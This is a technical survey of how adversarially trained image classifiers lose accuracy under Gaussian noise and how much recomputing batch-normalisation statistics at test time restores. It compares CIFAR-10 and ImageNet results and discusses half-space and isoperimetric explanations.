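# Adversarially trained image classifiers under Gaussian noise, and how much test-time normalisation restores

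## Adversarial training, Gaussian noise and batch normalisation

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way fail on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered very slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered images, within a set limit on how far each may differ from the original.

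Adversarially trained networks resist small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, but large random changes can make them misclassify almost every image. In *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs to withstand changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. It classified 62.8% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.4% under strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. They then used noisy images to recompute the means and variances that normalise the network's internal signals, without changing any learned weights, and accuracy under noise rose to 44.9%.

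The noise had evidently left intact much of the information the network needed to recognise the objects. The same correction raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, trained only on clean images, from 0.3% to only 7.7%, so adversarial training must contribute something that the correction makes usable. The main measurements on this question date from 2019 to 2021 and concern convolutional networks of that period.

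### The training objective and the attack

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L small over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

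For each training image, the inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts θ to lower the loss on that worst version. The limit ε is the attack radius, and its meaning depends on how one measures δ. Under the ℓ∞ measure, ε caps the change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with a radius of 4/255 can alter every value in the image by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 measure, ε caps the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

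Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left[\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\right]$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change increases the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to within those limits. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) describes the ℓ2 attack, in which the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

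Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks with ε = 8/255, using seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. Seven steps can cover 14/255, far enough to reach the limit and then move along it. The network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step version of the attack, while the same design trained only on clean images scored 95.2% on clean images. Nandy and colleagues used a similar recipe for their own CIFAR-10 models, with ten steps of ε/4 for ℓ∞ training. They also stopped training early, keeping the version that best resisted attack on 1,000 held-out images.

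A stronger attack than PGD might exist, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker. Mądry and colleagues tested how loose that bound might be by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will do little better, but it does not rule out rare, much more damaging changes to an image that gradients fail to find.

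### How large Gaussian noise is

Adding Gaussian noise to an image requires no knowledge of the network. An independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, is added to each pixel value. About two thirds of the values change by less than σ, and about one in twenty change by more than 2σ.

These small shifts add up over thousands of values. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used the fact that the total length of the noise is almost always close to σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072, and noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54. For an ImageNet picture cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528, and noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194. An ℓ∞ attack with radius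 4/255 can change the same picture by a length of at most 6.1. The noise that brought the ResNet-50 down to 0.4% was therefore about 32 times as long as the longest change possible in its adversarial training.

Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 (about 26 brightness steps) looks like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, which is obvious but doesn't prevent recognition. At σ = 0.25 fine texture disappears, while outlines and large patches of colour remain. At σ = 0.5 the noise shifts nearly a third of the pixel values by more than half the full brightness range, and the picture looks like coloured static with a shape in it. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) grades 0.1 as mild, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as strong. These grades are only a convention, based on perceived degradation in preliminary experiments.

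Noisy pictures can retain enough information for a machine to classify most of them. Ford and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet pictures and tested them on noise of the same strength. Accuracy was 65.2% at σ = 0.4 and 59.7% at σ = 0.6, against 75.9% for a network trained and tested on clean pictures. Near-zero accuracy at σ = 0.5 is therefore a failure of the particular network, since the pictures are still largely recognisable. The same σ is a harsher test on CIFAR-10, where a network trained and tested at σ = 0.25 reached 62.2%, compared with 96.0% when the noise was negligible. This is probably because an object in a large photograph covers many more pixels than one in a thumbnail, so random errors average out better.

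### Batch normalisation

The constants that Nandy and colleagues recomputed belong to batch normalisation, a type of layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. A convolutional network processes an image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers (activations) recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Batch normalisation puts every channel on a common scale:

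$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+c}}, \qquad y = \gamma\,\hat{x}+\beta$$

Here x is an activation, μ and s² are a mean and a variance for its channel, and c is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalisation where that works better.

The source of μ and s² differs between training and use. In training, the layer computes them from each mini-batch (the group of images that the network processes together), pooling all the images and all positions in the channel. The normalised channel therefore has mean zero and variance one, but the output for one image depends on the others in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a finished classifier's answer to depend on the image alone, so after training they fixed μ and s² at averages over many training mini-batches, with a small correction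 to the variance for batch size. A running average kept during training serves the same purpose. With these fixed values, called the stored statistics, the layer applies the same linear formula to every image.

The formula gives the right scale only while new images produce activations like those in training. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and noise moves these to 5 and 4. The stored statistics then normalise the channel to a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the next layer receives inputs on a scale its weights were not trained on. Adversarial training does not obviously prevent this, because each attacked image in its mini-batches lies within ε of a clean one, and the stored statistics therefore describe nearly clean images. Nandy and colleagues attribute the failure under distribution shift to this mismatch between the stored statistics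 and those of the new images. Their remedy, test-time normalisation, replaces the stored μ and s² with values computed on images with the same kind of noise.

### The datasets and their noise severities

Almost all the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 10 classes. The version of ImageNet that these studies use has 1,281,167 training and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives these image counts for both datasets. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 but a hundred times better than guessing on ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class, to make repeated training practical.

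*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, corrupted versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Each applies 15 main corruptions at five severities. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse); the rest cover blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as pixelation. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the benchmark only for testing, not for training. The data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), repeats the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at each severity, so differences between severities do not come from different pictures.

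The word "severity" hides a large difference between the two benchmarks. The Python library yamle includes code adapted from the benchmark's own, with these values of σ for Gaussian noise:

| Severity | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between the two mildest levels in ImageNet-C, and neither benchmark reaches σ = 0.5. A good score on CIFAR-10-C noise is therefore no evidence of accuracy at σ = 0.25 or 0.5. Papers also tend to report one average over all five severities, which on ImageNet-C combines light and very heavy noise.

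A network that Ford and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4 correctly classified 57% of ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a vision model's internal representations, omits severity 5 on the grounds that the corruption often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Given Ford and colleagues' result, that is too pessimistic for Gaussian noise.

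That 57% holds only when the researcher adds the noise in memory and passes the image straight to the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, and on those files Ford and colleagues saw the same network drop to 10%, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 67.5% in memory and 40.3% on the files, while a standard network scored 40.3% in memory and 36.6% on the files. The compression removed most of the benefit of training on noise, so results from the files are not comparable with results from freshly added noise. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem, because its files store pixel values without JPEG compression.

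A smaller complication is that the benchmark code clips every noisy value to the range from 0 to 1. A black pixel can then only get brighter, by about 0.15 on average at σ = 0.38, so clipped noise lightens dark areas and darkens bright ones. Clipping also shortens the noise vector. The σ√n rule gives a length of about 147 for severity 5 on a 224 × 224 picture, but *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports a measured mean of 99.3. Clipping probably explains much of the gap. Even so, 99.3 is about 33 times the ℓ2 radius of 3 that Nandy and colleagues used for their other ImageNet model.

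### Three kinds of accuracy

"Robust" can refer to quite different measurements on the same network f:

- Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for an unaltered test image.
- Accuracy under noise is the probability that f(x + η) = y, where η is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise at a stated σ.
- Worst-case accuracy is the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within the attack radius ε.

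Hendrycks and Dietterich describe accuracy under noise as average-case performance and accuracy under attack as worst-case performance. Ford and colleagues express both through the error set, which is the set of all possible images that the network gets wrong. Accuracy under noise depends on how much of the noise around an image lands in that set, while worst-case accuracy depends only on how far the image is from the nearest point in it. Both definitions assume that the correct label stays the same after the change, which is safe for an attack of 4/255 but less so for the heaviest noise on small images.

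Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. Accuracy under noise would be at least as high as worst-case accuracy if the noise stayed within the attack radius. At σ = 0.5, the noisy image lies far outside that radius, where the guarantee that adversarial training aims for does not apply, so accuracy under noise can be higher or lower than either of the other two.

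The two robustness measures also differ in how reliable their reported values are. Accuracy under noise can be estimated as precisely as needed by drawing more samples. Computing worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard for each test image, as Ford and colleagues point out, so published figures are nearly always accuracies under a particular attack, and a better attack can lower them later.

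## How much accuracy is lost at each noise level

Adversarially trained classifiers fail under strong Gaussian noise on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when they use their stored normalisation statistics. Under weaker noise, they are more accurate than standard models on CIFAR-10 but usually less accurate on ImageNet. Most of the measurements date from 2019 to 2021, with one set from 2025.

### Accuracy from σ = 0 to σ = 0.75

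Nandy and colleagues covered the widest range of noise levels, testing three networks on each dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and used ResNet-50 networks released by other groups for ImageNet. Both designs use batch normalisation throughout. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, as a mean over five runs with newly drawn noise, plus or minus two standard deviations.

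| Dataset | Training | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.2 | 10.9 ± 0.88 | 10.6 ± 0.76 | 10.5 ± 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 82.1 | 40.2 ± 4.56 | 16.1 ± 7.85 | 12.2 ± 5.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 1 | 81.6 | 47.5 ± 5.10 | 21.5 ± 7.79 | 14.3 ± 5.63 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.2 | 11.8 ± 0.22 | 0.3 ± 0.01 | 0.1 ± 0.00 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.8 | 3.9 ± 0.03 | 0.4 ± 0.01 | 0.2 ± 0.01 |
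| ImageNet | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 59.8 | 9.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.01 | 0.3 ± 0.00 |

On ImageNet, noise at σ = 0.25 removes most of the accuracy, and at σ = 0.5 all three networks score below 1%. At σ = 0.25 the standard model is the most accurate, at 11.8%, and the ℓ∞-trained model the least, at 3.9%. The adversarially trained models lead at σ = 0.5, but by less than a percentage point, which has no practical value. (The paper's prose swaps the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores at this level; its table has 0.4% for ℓ∞ and 0.9% for ℓ2.) *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper on the same ImageNet models, also reports 60.9% accuracy at σ = 0.5 for a ResNet-50 trained on noise of that level.

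On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the standard model scores 10.9%, which is hardly better than guessing among ten classes. The ℓ∞-trained model still scores 40.2% and the ℓ2-trained model 47.5%, though both have lost much of their accuracy. At σ = 0.5 they score 16.1% and 21.5%, and by σ = 0.75 they too are close to guessing.

The ℓ2-trained network scores higher than the ℓ∞-trained one at every noise level on both datasets, although its clean accuracy is slightly lower. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255 can change an image by up to 1.7 in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1 for the ℓ2 attack. On ImageNet, the limits are 6.1 and 3, so larger training attacks don't explain the ℓ2 network's advantage on either dataset. One possible reason is that an ℓ2 limit treats all directions of change alike, as Gaussian noise does, but these experiments don't test that.

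The large spreads for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models should be read with some caution. If each of the 10,000 test images receives its own random noise, the accuracy of a fixed network should vary by no more than about one point either way. The standard model's spread roughly fits this, but the ℓ∞-trained model's spread at σ = 0.5 is nearly eight points. Nandy and colleagues do not explain the excess. Adding the same noise pattern to many images within a run could produce it. Retraining the network for each run could too, but then the clean accuracies should also vary, and they do not.

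The scores at σ = 0.5 are averages over runs that varied widely. The range within two standard deviations of the ℓ∞-trained model's mean is about 8% to 24%, so a single run might show no advantage over the standard model. At σ = 0.75, the ℓ∞-trained model's average lead is 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The leads of about 30 and 37 points at σ = 0.25 are far larger than any of the spreads between runs.

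### Milder noise in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

The corruption benchmarks cover the lower end of the noise range, especially on CIFAR-10, where the strongest Gaussian noise has σ = 0.10. They also include other kinds of noise. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, so its strength depends on brightness. Impulse noise replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones. Speckle noise, which is not one of the main 15 corruptions, grows in proportion to the pixel value.

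In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, along with a standard Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. The workshop paper by Nandy and colleagues has the matching results for ImageNet-C. The table combines both sets of results, with accuracy in per cent averaged over the five severity levels.

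| Noise | CIFAR-10-C, standard | CIFAR-10-C, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet-C, standard | ImageNet-C, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ImageNet-C, ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | – | – | 31.5 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| Shot | 59.3 | 82.8 | 29.6 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Impulse | 53.3 | 68.8 | 26.3 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Speckle | 62.8 | 81.8 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 30.1 |

Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of this comparison because they were also testing networks trained on it. For the other three kinds of noise, adversarial training raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy by 15 to 24 points. Average accuracy over all the corruptions they included rose much less, from 76.3% to 80.9%, partly because adversarial training reduced accuracy on fog and contrast.

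On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained networks are less accurate than the standard one under every type of noise. Under Gaussian noise, the gap is 7.5 points with ℓ∞ training and 8.1 with ℓ2 training. Under impulse noise, it reaches 11.7 points with ℓ∞ training. Kireev and colleagues report that Rusak and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet-C to test adversarially trained models from three earlier papers and found no overall improvement over standard training.

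A rough calculation suggests that the ImageNet-C averages, which cover noise from σ = 0.08 to 0.38, don't hide an advantage for the ℓ∞-trained network at the mild end. Its deficits over the five severities of Gaussian noise add up to 37.5 points. At σ = 0.25, close to severity 4, its deficit with freshly added noise is only 7.9 points, and the deficit must shrink at higher noise levels because both networks are near zero by σ = 0.5. The two strongest severities can therefore account for at most about 16 of the 37.5 points, so the deficits at the three milder ones, with σ between 0.08 and 0.18, must average seven points or more. This assumes that scores on the benchmark's stored files are close to those with fresh noise, which is only approximately true.

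A more recent CIFAR-10 result shows a similarly moderate loss, probably under mild noise. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four ResNet-18 networks trained with newer variants of adversarial training, three of which also use the outputs of a larger robust network. Under Gaussian noise the four scored between 70.9% and 75.7%, about eight or nine points below their clean accuracies. The table of noise results gives no σ, but the noise was most likely a good deal weaker than σ = 0.25, at which the ResNet-18 of Nandy and colleagues, trained with the same attack radius of 8/255, lost 42 points. The noise comparison includes no standard model, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy came from adversarial training.

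Zhao and colleagues also broke the scores down by class, which the older papers did not. Accuracy on each network's worst class fell by 13 to 17 points under noise, up to about twice the average loss. The best of the four by this measure classified 74.8% of all noisy images correctly but only 54.7% of those in its worst class. Average accuracy can therefore understate the effect of noise on classes that a network already classifies poorly.

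### Stored files and freshly added noise

All the ImageNet-C scores in the table come from the benchmark's JPEG files. Testing on these files instead of adding the noise in memory can lower a network's accuracy by more than any of the deficits above, as it did for Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network. That network classified a picture of a space shuttle correctly with 99% confidence when the noise was added in memory, but classified the stored version as a submarine with 52% confidence.

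The loss was about as large for shot and impulse noise as for Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues attribute the loss to subtle artefacts that JPEG compression leaves in noisy pictures. They could not run the test on an adversarially trained ImageNet network because they found none in 2019 that was both openly available and robust enough.

Two results from Nandy and colleagues make it unlikely that compression caused the adversarially trained networks' poor ImageNet-C scores. First, the ℓ∞-trained network also scored far below the standard one at σ = 0.25, where the noise was freshly drawn for each run. Second, JPEG compression, which is itself one of the 15 corruptions, lowered the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy by only 3.4 points from its clean score and the ℓ2-trained network's by 3.7, compared with 21.8 for the standard network. Compression may still change the size of the gap on noisy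 pictures, because its artefacts look different there. It did not affect the CIFAR-10 gains, since the CIFAR-10-C files are uncompressed.

### The effect of the attack radius

Before 2021, researchers testing robust models on corruptions mostly used publicly available networks, whose makers had chosen the attack radius for resistance to attacks. Kireev and colleagues tested whether a different radius would work better against corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and averaged each network's accuracy over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and all five severities.

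Standard training gave about 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual radius of 8/255 gave only 73.8%, slightly worse than standard training. Kireev and colleagues attribute the drop to a trade-off with clean accuracy. A larger radius makes the network less sensitive to all changes, but it also causes more mistakes on unaltered images, and those mistakes carry over to the corrupted versions. The most attack-resistant network is therefore a poor choice if corruptions are the main concern.

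The same search on ImageNet-100 used the same network design with larger images, 224 × 224 pixels. The next table compares the best networks from each search. The last row uses what Kireev and colleagues call relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, in which the training attack changes the network's internal activations as well as the image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
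|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| ℓ2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Relaxed LPIPS | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |

Every form of adversarial training gained between 8 and 10 points on CIFAR-10-C and less than 1.5 points on ImageNet-100-C. The smallest gain, 0.2 points with ℓ∞ training, might disappear with a different random initialisation. These are also best-case figures, because Kireev and colleagues chose the radii by accuracy on the same corruptions they report, though they found that choosing on separate corruptions led to the same results.

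The sweep averages over 15 corruptions, only three of which are noise, and this average can hide opposite effects. The network that Ford and colleagues tested, with a radius of 8/255, gained 23.5 points on shot noise but lost 15 on contrast. A radius that is too large for the overall average may therefore still be good for noise. Neither the CIFAR-10 nor the ImageNet-100 search gives the best radius for noise alone.

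The two papers also disagree about the overall effect on CIFAR-10-C at 8/255. Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, while Kireev and colleagues found a loss of about 0.7. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings. The two papers also used different sets of corruptions, as Ford and colleagues included speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

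Mixing clean images into the training, as some methods do to protect clean accuracy, brought little further benefit. Kireev and colleagues compared training on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% adversarial images. On CIFAR-10-C, 75% and 100% did about equally well, and both did better than the smaller proportions. AdvProp, which keeps separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images during training, scored 82.9%, 0.2 points above ordinary ℓ∞ training.

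### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet disagree

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments differ in noise range, attack radius, clean accuracy and network design, as well as in their images. Comparing the results above can rule out some of these as the main cause.

Part of the contrast at σ = 0.25 is a floor effect. The standard CIFAR-10 model already scores at chance, so an adversarially trained model can hardly score lower. The standard ImageNet model scores 11.8%, far enough above the 0.1% expected from chance that an adversarially trained model can score much lower. But the disagreement remains without this effect. On the three kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C, the standard model scores between 53% and 63%, well above chance, and the adversarially trained network still scores much higher.

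The noise range does not explain the disagreement either. Kireev and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1, the same maximum as in CIFAR-10-C, to ImageNet-100 images and measured the average loss, which is lower when a network gives more probability to the correct class. Their ℓ2-trained network had only a slightly smaller loss than the standard one on these larger images, although adversarial training makes a large difference on CIFAR-10 at the same noise levels.

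Lower clean accuracy accounts for much of the ℓ∞-trained network's deficit on ImageNet-C. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 42% of its clean accuracy under the benchmark's Gaussian noise. If the ℓ∞-trained network kept the same proportion, it would score 26.3%. It actually scores 24.0%, so its lower clean accuracy accounts for about 5 of the 7.5 points by which it trails the standard model. At σ = 0.25, the ℓ2-trained network and the standard model both keep 16% of their clean accuracy, so lower clean accuracy could explain the ℓ2-trained network's whole deficit. The ℓ∞-trained network keeps only 6%, so noise does it proportionally more harm.

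But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount on both datasets, so this loss cannot explain why it helps under noise on CIFAR-10 and not on ImageNet. In Nandy and colleagues' experiments, ℓ∞ training lowered clean accuracy by 13.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a much larger comparison, also found similar losses on the two datasets. It compared the clean accuracies of published robust models with those of standard networks of the same design. The average drop was 7.9 points for 41 CIFAR-10 models with a radius of 8/255, and 8.5 points for 30 ImageNet models with a radius of 4/255.

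Network design affects the scores, as the conflicting results at 8/255 suggest, but it is not the main cause of the difference between the datasets. Kireev and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 on both and chose the radius separately for each, yet the gain was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and below 1 on ImageNet. This also suggests that a better radius can prevent the harm on ImageNet but not produce a gain as large as the one on CIFAR-10.

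The size of the attack radius relative to the noise also matters. The usual ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10, so the same noise is twice as large relative to the perturbations used in training. At σ = 0.25, the noise is 8 times the radius for Nandy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and 16 times the radius for their ImageNet one. It is therefore fairer to compare the ImageNet result with CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where the ratio is also 16.

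To compare the two datasets, one can subtract chance accuracy from each score and divide by the same difference on clean images. For the two ℓ∞-trained networks at a ratio of 16, the resulting share is 8% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The ℓ2-trained networks also roughly agree when the ratio is the length of the noise divided by the ℓ2 radius. On ImageNet, the share is 16% at a ratio of 32 (σ = 0.25). On CIFAR-10, it is 16% at a ratio of 28 and 6% at 42.

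These results suggest that adversarial training protects against noise well beyond the attack radius, but that the protection runs out at a similar multiple of that radius on both datasets. The evidence is thin, because there are only a handful of points and the CIFAR-10 scores at σ = 0.5 vary widely between runs. The ratio of noise to attack radius also cannot be the only factor, because standard networks tolerate mild noise even though their radius is zero, which makes the ratio infinite for any noise.

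The standard networks account for the other half of the disagreement. At σ = 0.25, the standard ImageNet network keeps 16% of its accuracy above guessing, compared with 1% for the standard CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary training on ImageNet evidently already produces some tolerance to noise, which leaves less for adversarial training to add. Image size is a likely reason, as it is for the similar difference between networks trained on noise.

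The number of classes is a less likely explanation, because the gain from adversarial training was still very small on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of the classes of the full dataset. Ford and colleagues note that Hendrycks and Dietterich saw adversarial training improve robustness to corruptions on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. That also points to picture size, but smaller pictures show less detail too, and the training sets differ in size and content. Training one network design on ImageNet pictures at several resolutions, with several radii at each and the noise scores reported separately, would show how much of the disagreement comes from picture size and how much from the radius.

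## Why resistance to small attacks does not guarantee resistance to large noise

Adversarial training moves the errors nearest to a clean image further away. If the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications is flat, geometry predicts that the network will also make fewer mistakes in Gaussian noise. Networks tested in mild noise roughly fit this prediction, but at σ = 0.25 and above, an adversarially trained ImageNet network makes far more mistakes than predicted. A different explanation, based on fine and coarse detail in images, fits the gains on CIFAR-10 but not the losses on ImageNet. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2021, and the later experiments and theory from 2023 to 2026.

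### The half-space relation

Suppose a network classifies a clean image x₀ correctly, and all the errors around it lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d. This is called the half-space model because a flat boundary divides the space of possible images in two. Let w be the unit vector pointing from x₀ to the nearest point on the boundary. The network misclassifies the noisy image x₀ + η when the noise η moves it at least d in that direction, or w·η ≥ d.

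The quantity w·η is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and that sum is 1. Its standard deviation is therefore σ, however many pixel values the image has. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, the error rate μ in noise is

$$\mu = P(w\cdot\eta \ge d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

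Here μ is an error rate, not the channel mean of batch normalisation. When μ is below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the minus sign makes the distance positive.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a 1% error rate under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, and multiplying its size by σ puts the nearest error about 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 5.54 from the clean one, or 24 times as far. The gap is this large because extra pixel values lengthen the noise without moving the image closer to the boundary. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the error.

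Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far an image must be moved in a random direction before the predicted class changes. For flat boundaries, they proved that this distance is of the order of √n times the distance to the nearest error, where n is the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, √n is about 388, so a classifier can be easy to attack and still tolerate random changes hundreds of times larger than the attack.

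They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst change, but only within m randomly chosen dimensions, and the factor then becomes √(n/m). On four standard networks, the measured distances were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, with m as low as a hundredth of n. That comparison did not include purely random noise (m = 1) or any adversarially trained network.

### How closely networks follow the relation

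Ford and colleagues tested the relation on individual images. For each image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Under the half-space model, the distance to that error is 2.33σ. They grouped the results for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks 50 images at a time, and most lay close to this line. In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. Under the relation, the nearest such error should be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189.

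The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the half-space model's prediction. It tolerated less noise than the model predicts from the distances between clean images and their nearest errors. On average, adversarial training and training on noise each increased both this distance and the tolerable σ, but adversarial training mainly increased the distance, while training on noise mainly increased the tolerable σ.

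This is good evidence for the half-space model close to the clean image, but the experiment searched for errors only up to a distance of 1, which corresponds to a 1% error rate at σ = 0.43. The experiment also measured the noise level at which errors begin, rather than the level at which most noisy copies fail. A network can follow the relation at low noise and then lose accuracy much faster than the relation predicts as the noise grows.

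On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial training made a network less accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues compared the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with a standard one. On clean digits, the two networks had similar accuracy, at 98.4% for the adversarially trained network and 99.2% for the standard one. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, the adversarially trained network scored 78.2% and the standard one 96.9%. In pepper noise, which overwrites scattered pixels, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network did better in only one of the four random tests, the one that shifted pixels slightly out of place (93.2% against 89.5%).

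Ford and colleagues attribute this exception to thresholding. Nearly all the pixels in an MNIST digit are close to black or white, so a network can resist a small change to every pixel by treating each one as either dark or light. Gaussian noise has no upper limit and pushes some pixels across the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, noise at σ = 0.3 would turn about 5% of the black pixels light. The network had learned a defence specific to small changes, and its errors no longer lay beyond a roughly flat boundary.

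### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives a related result without assuming that the boundary is flat. Add Gaussian noise to an image many times, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

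The two sides are equal when the set of errors is a half-space. For any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues ran a 200-step attack on five networks from each of 1,000 noisy copies per image, and found median distances already close to this limit. A network near the limit can become much harder to attack around noisy images only by making fewer errors on those images.

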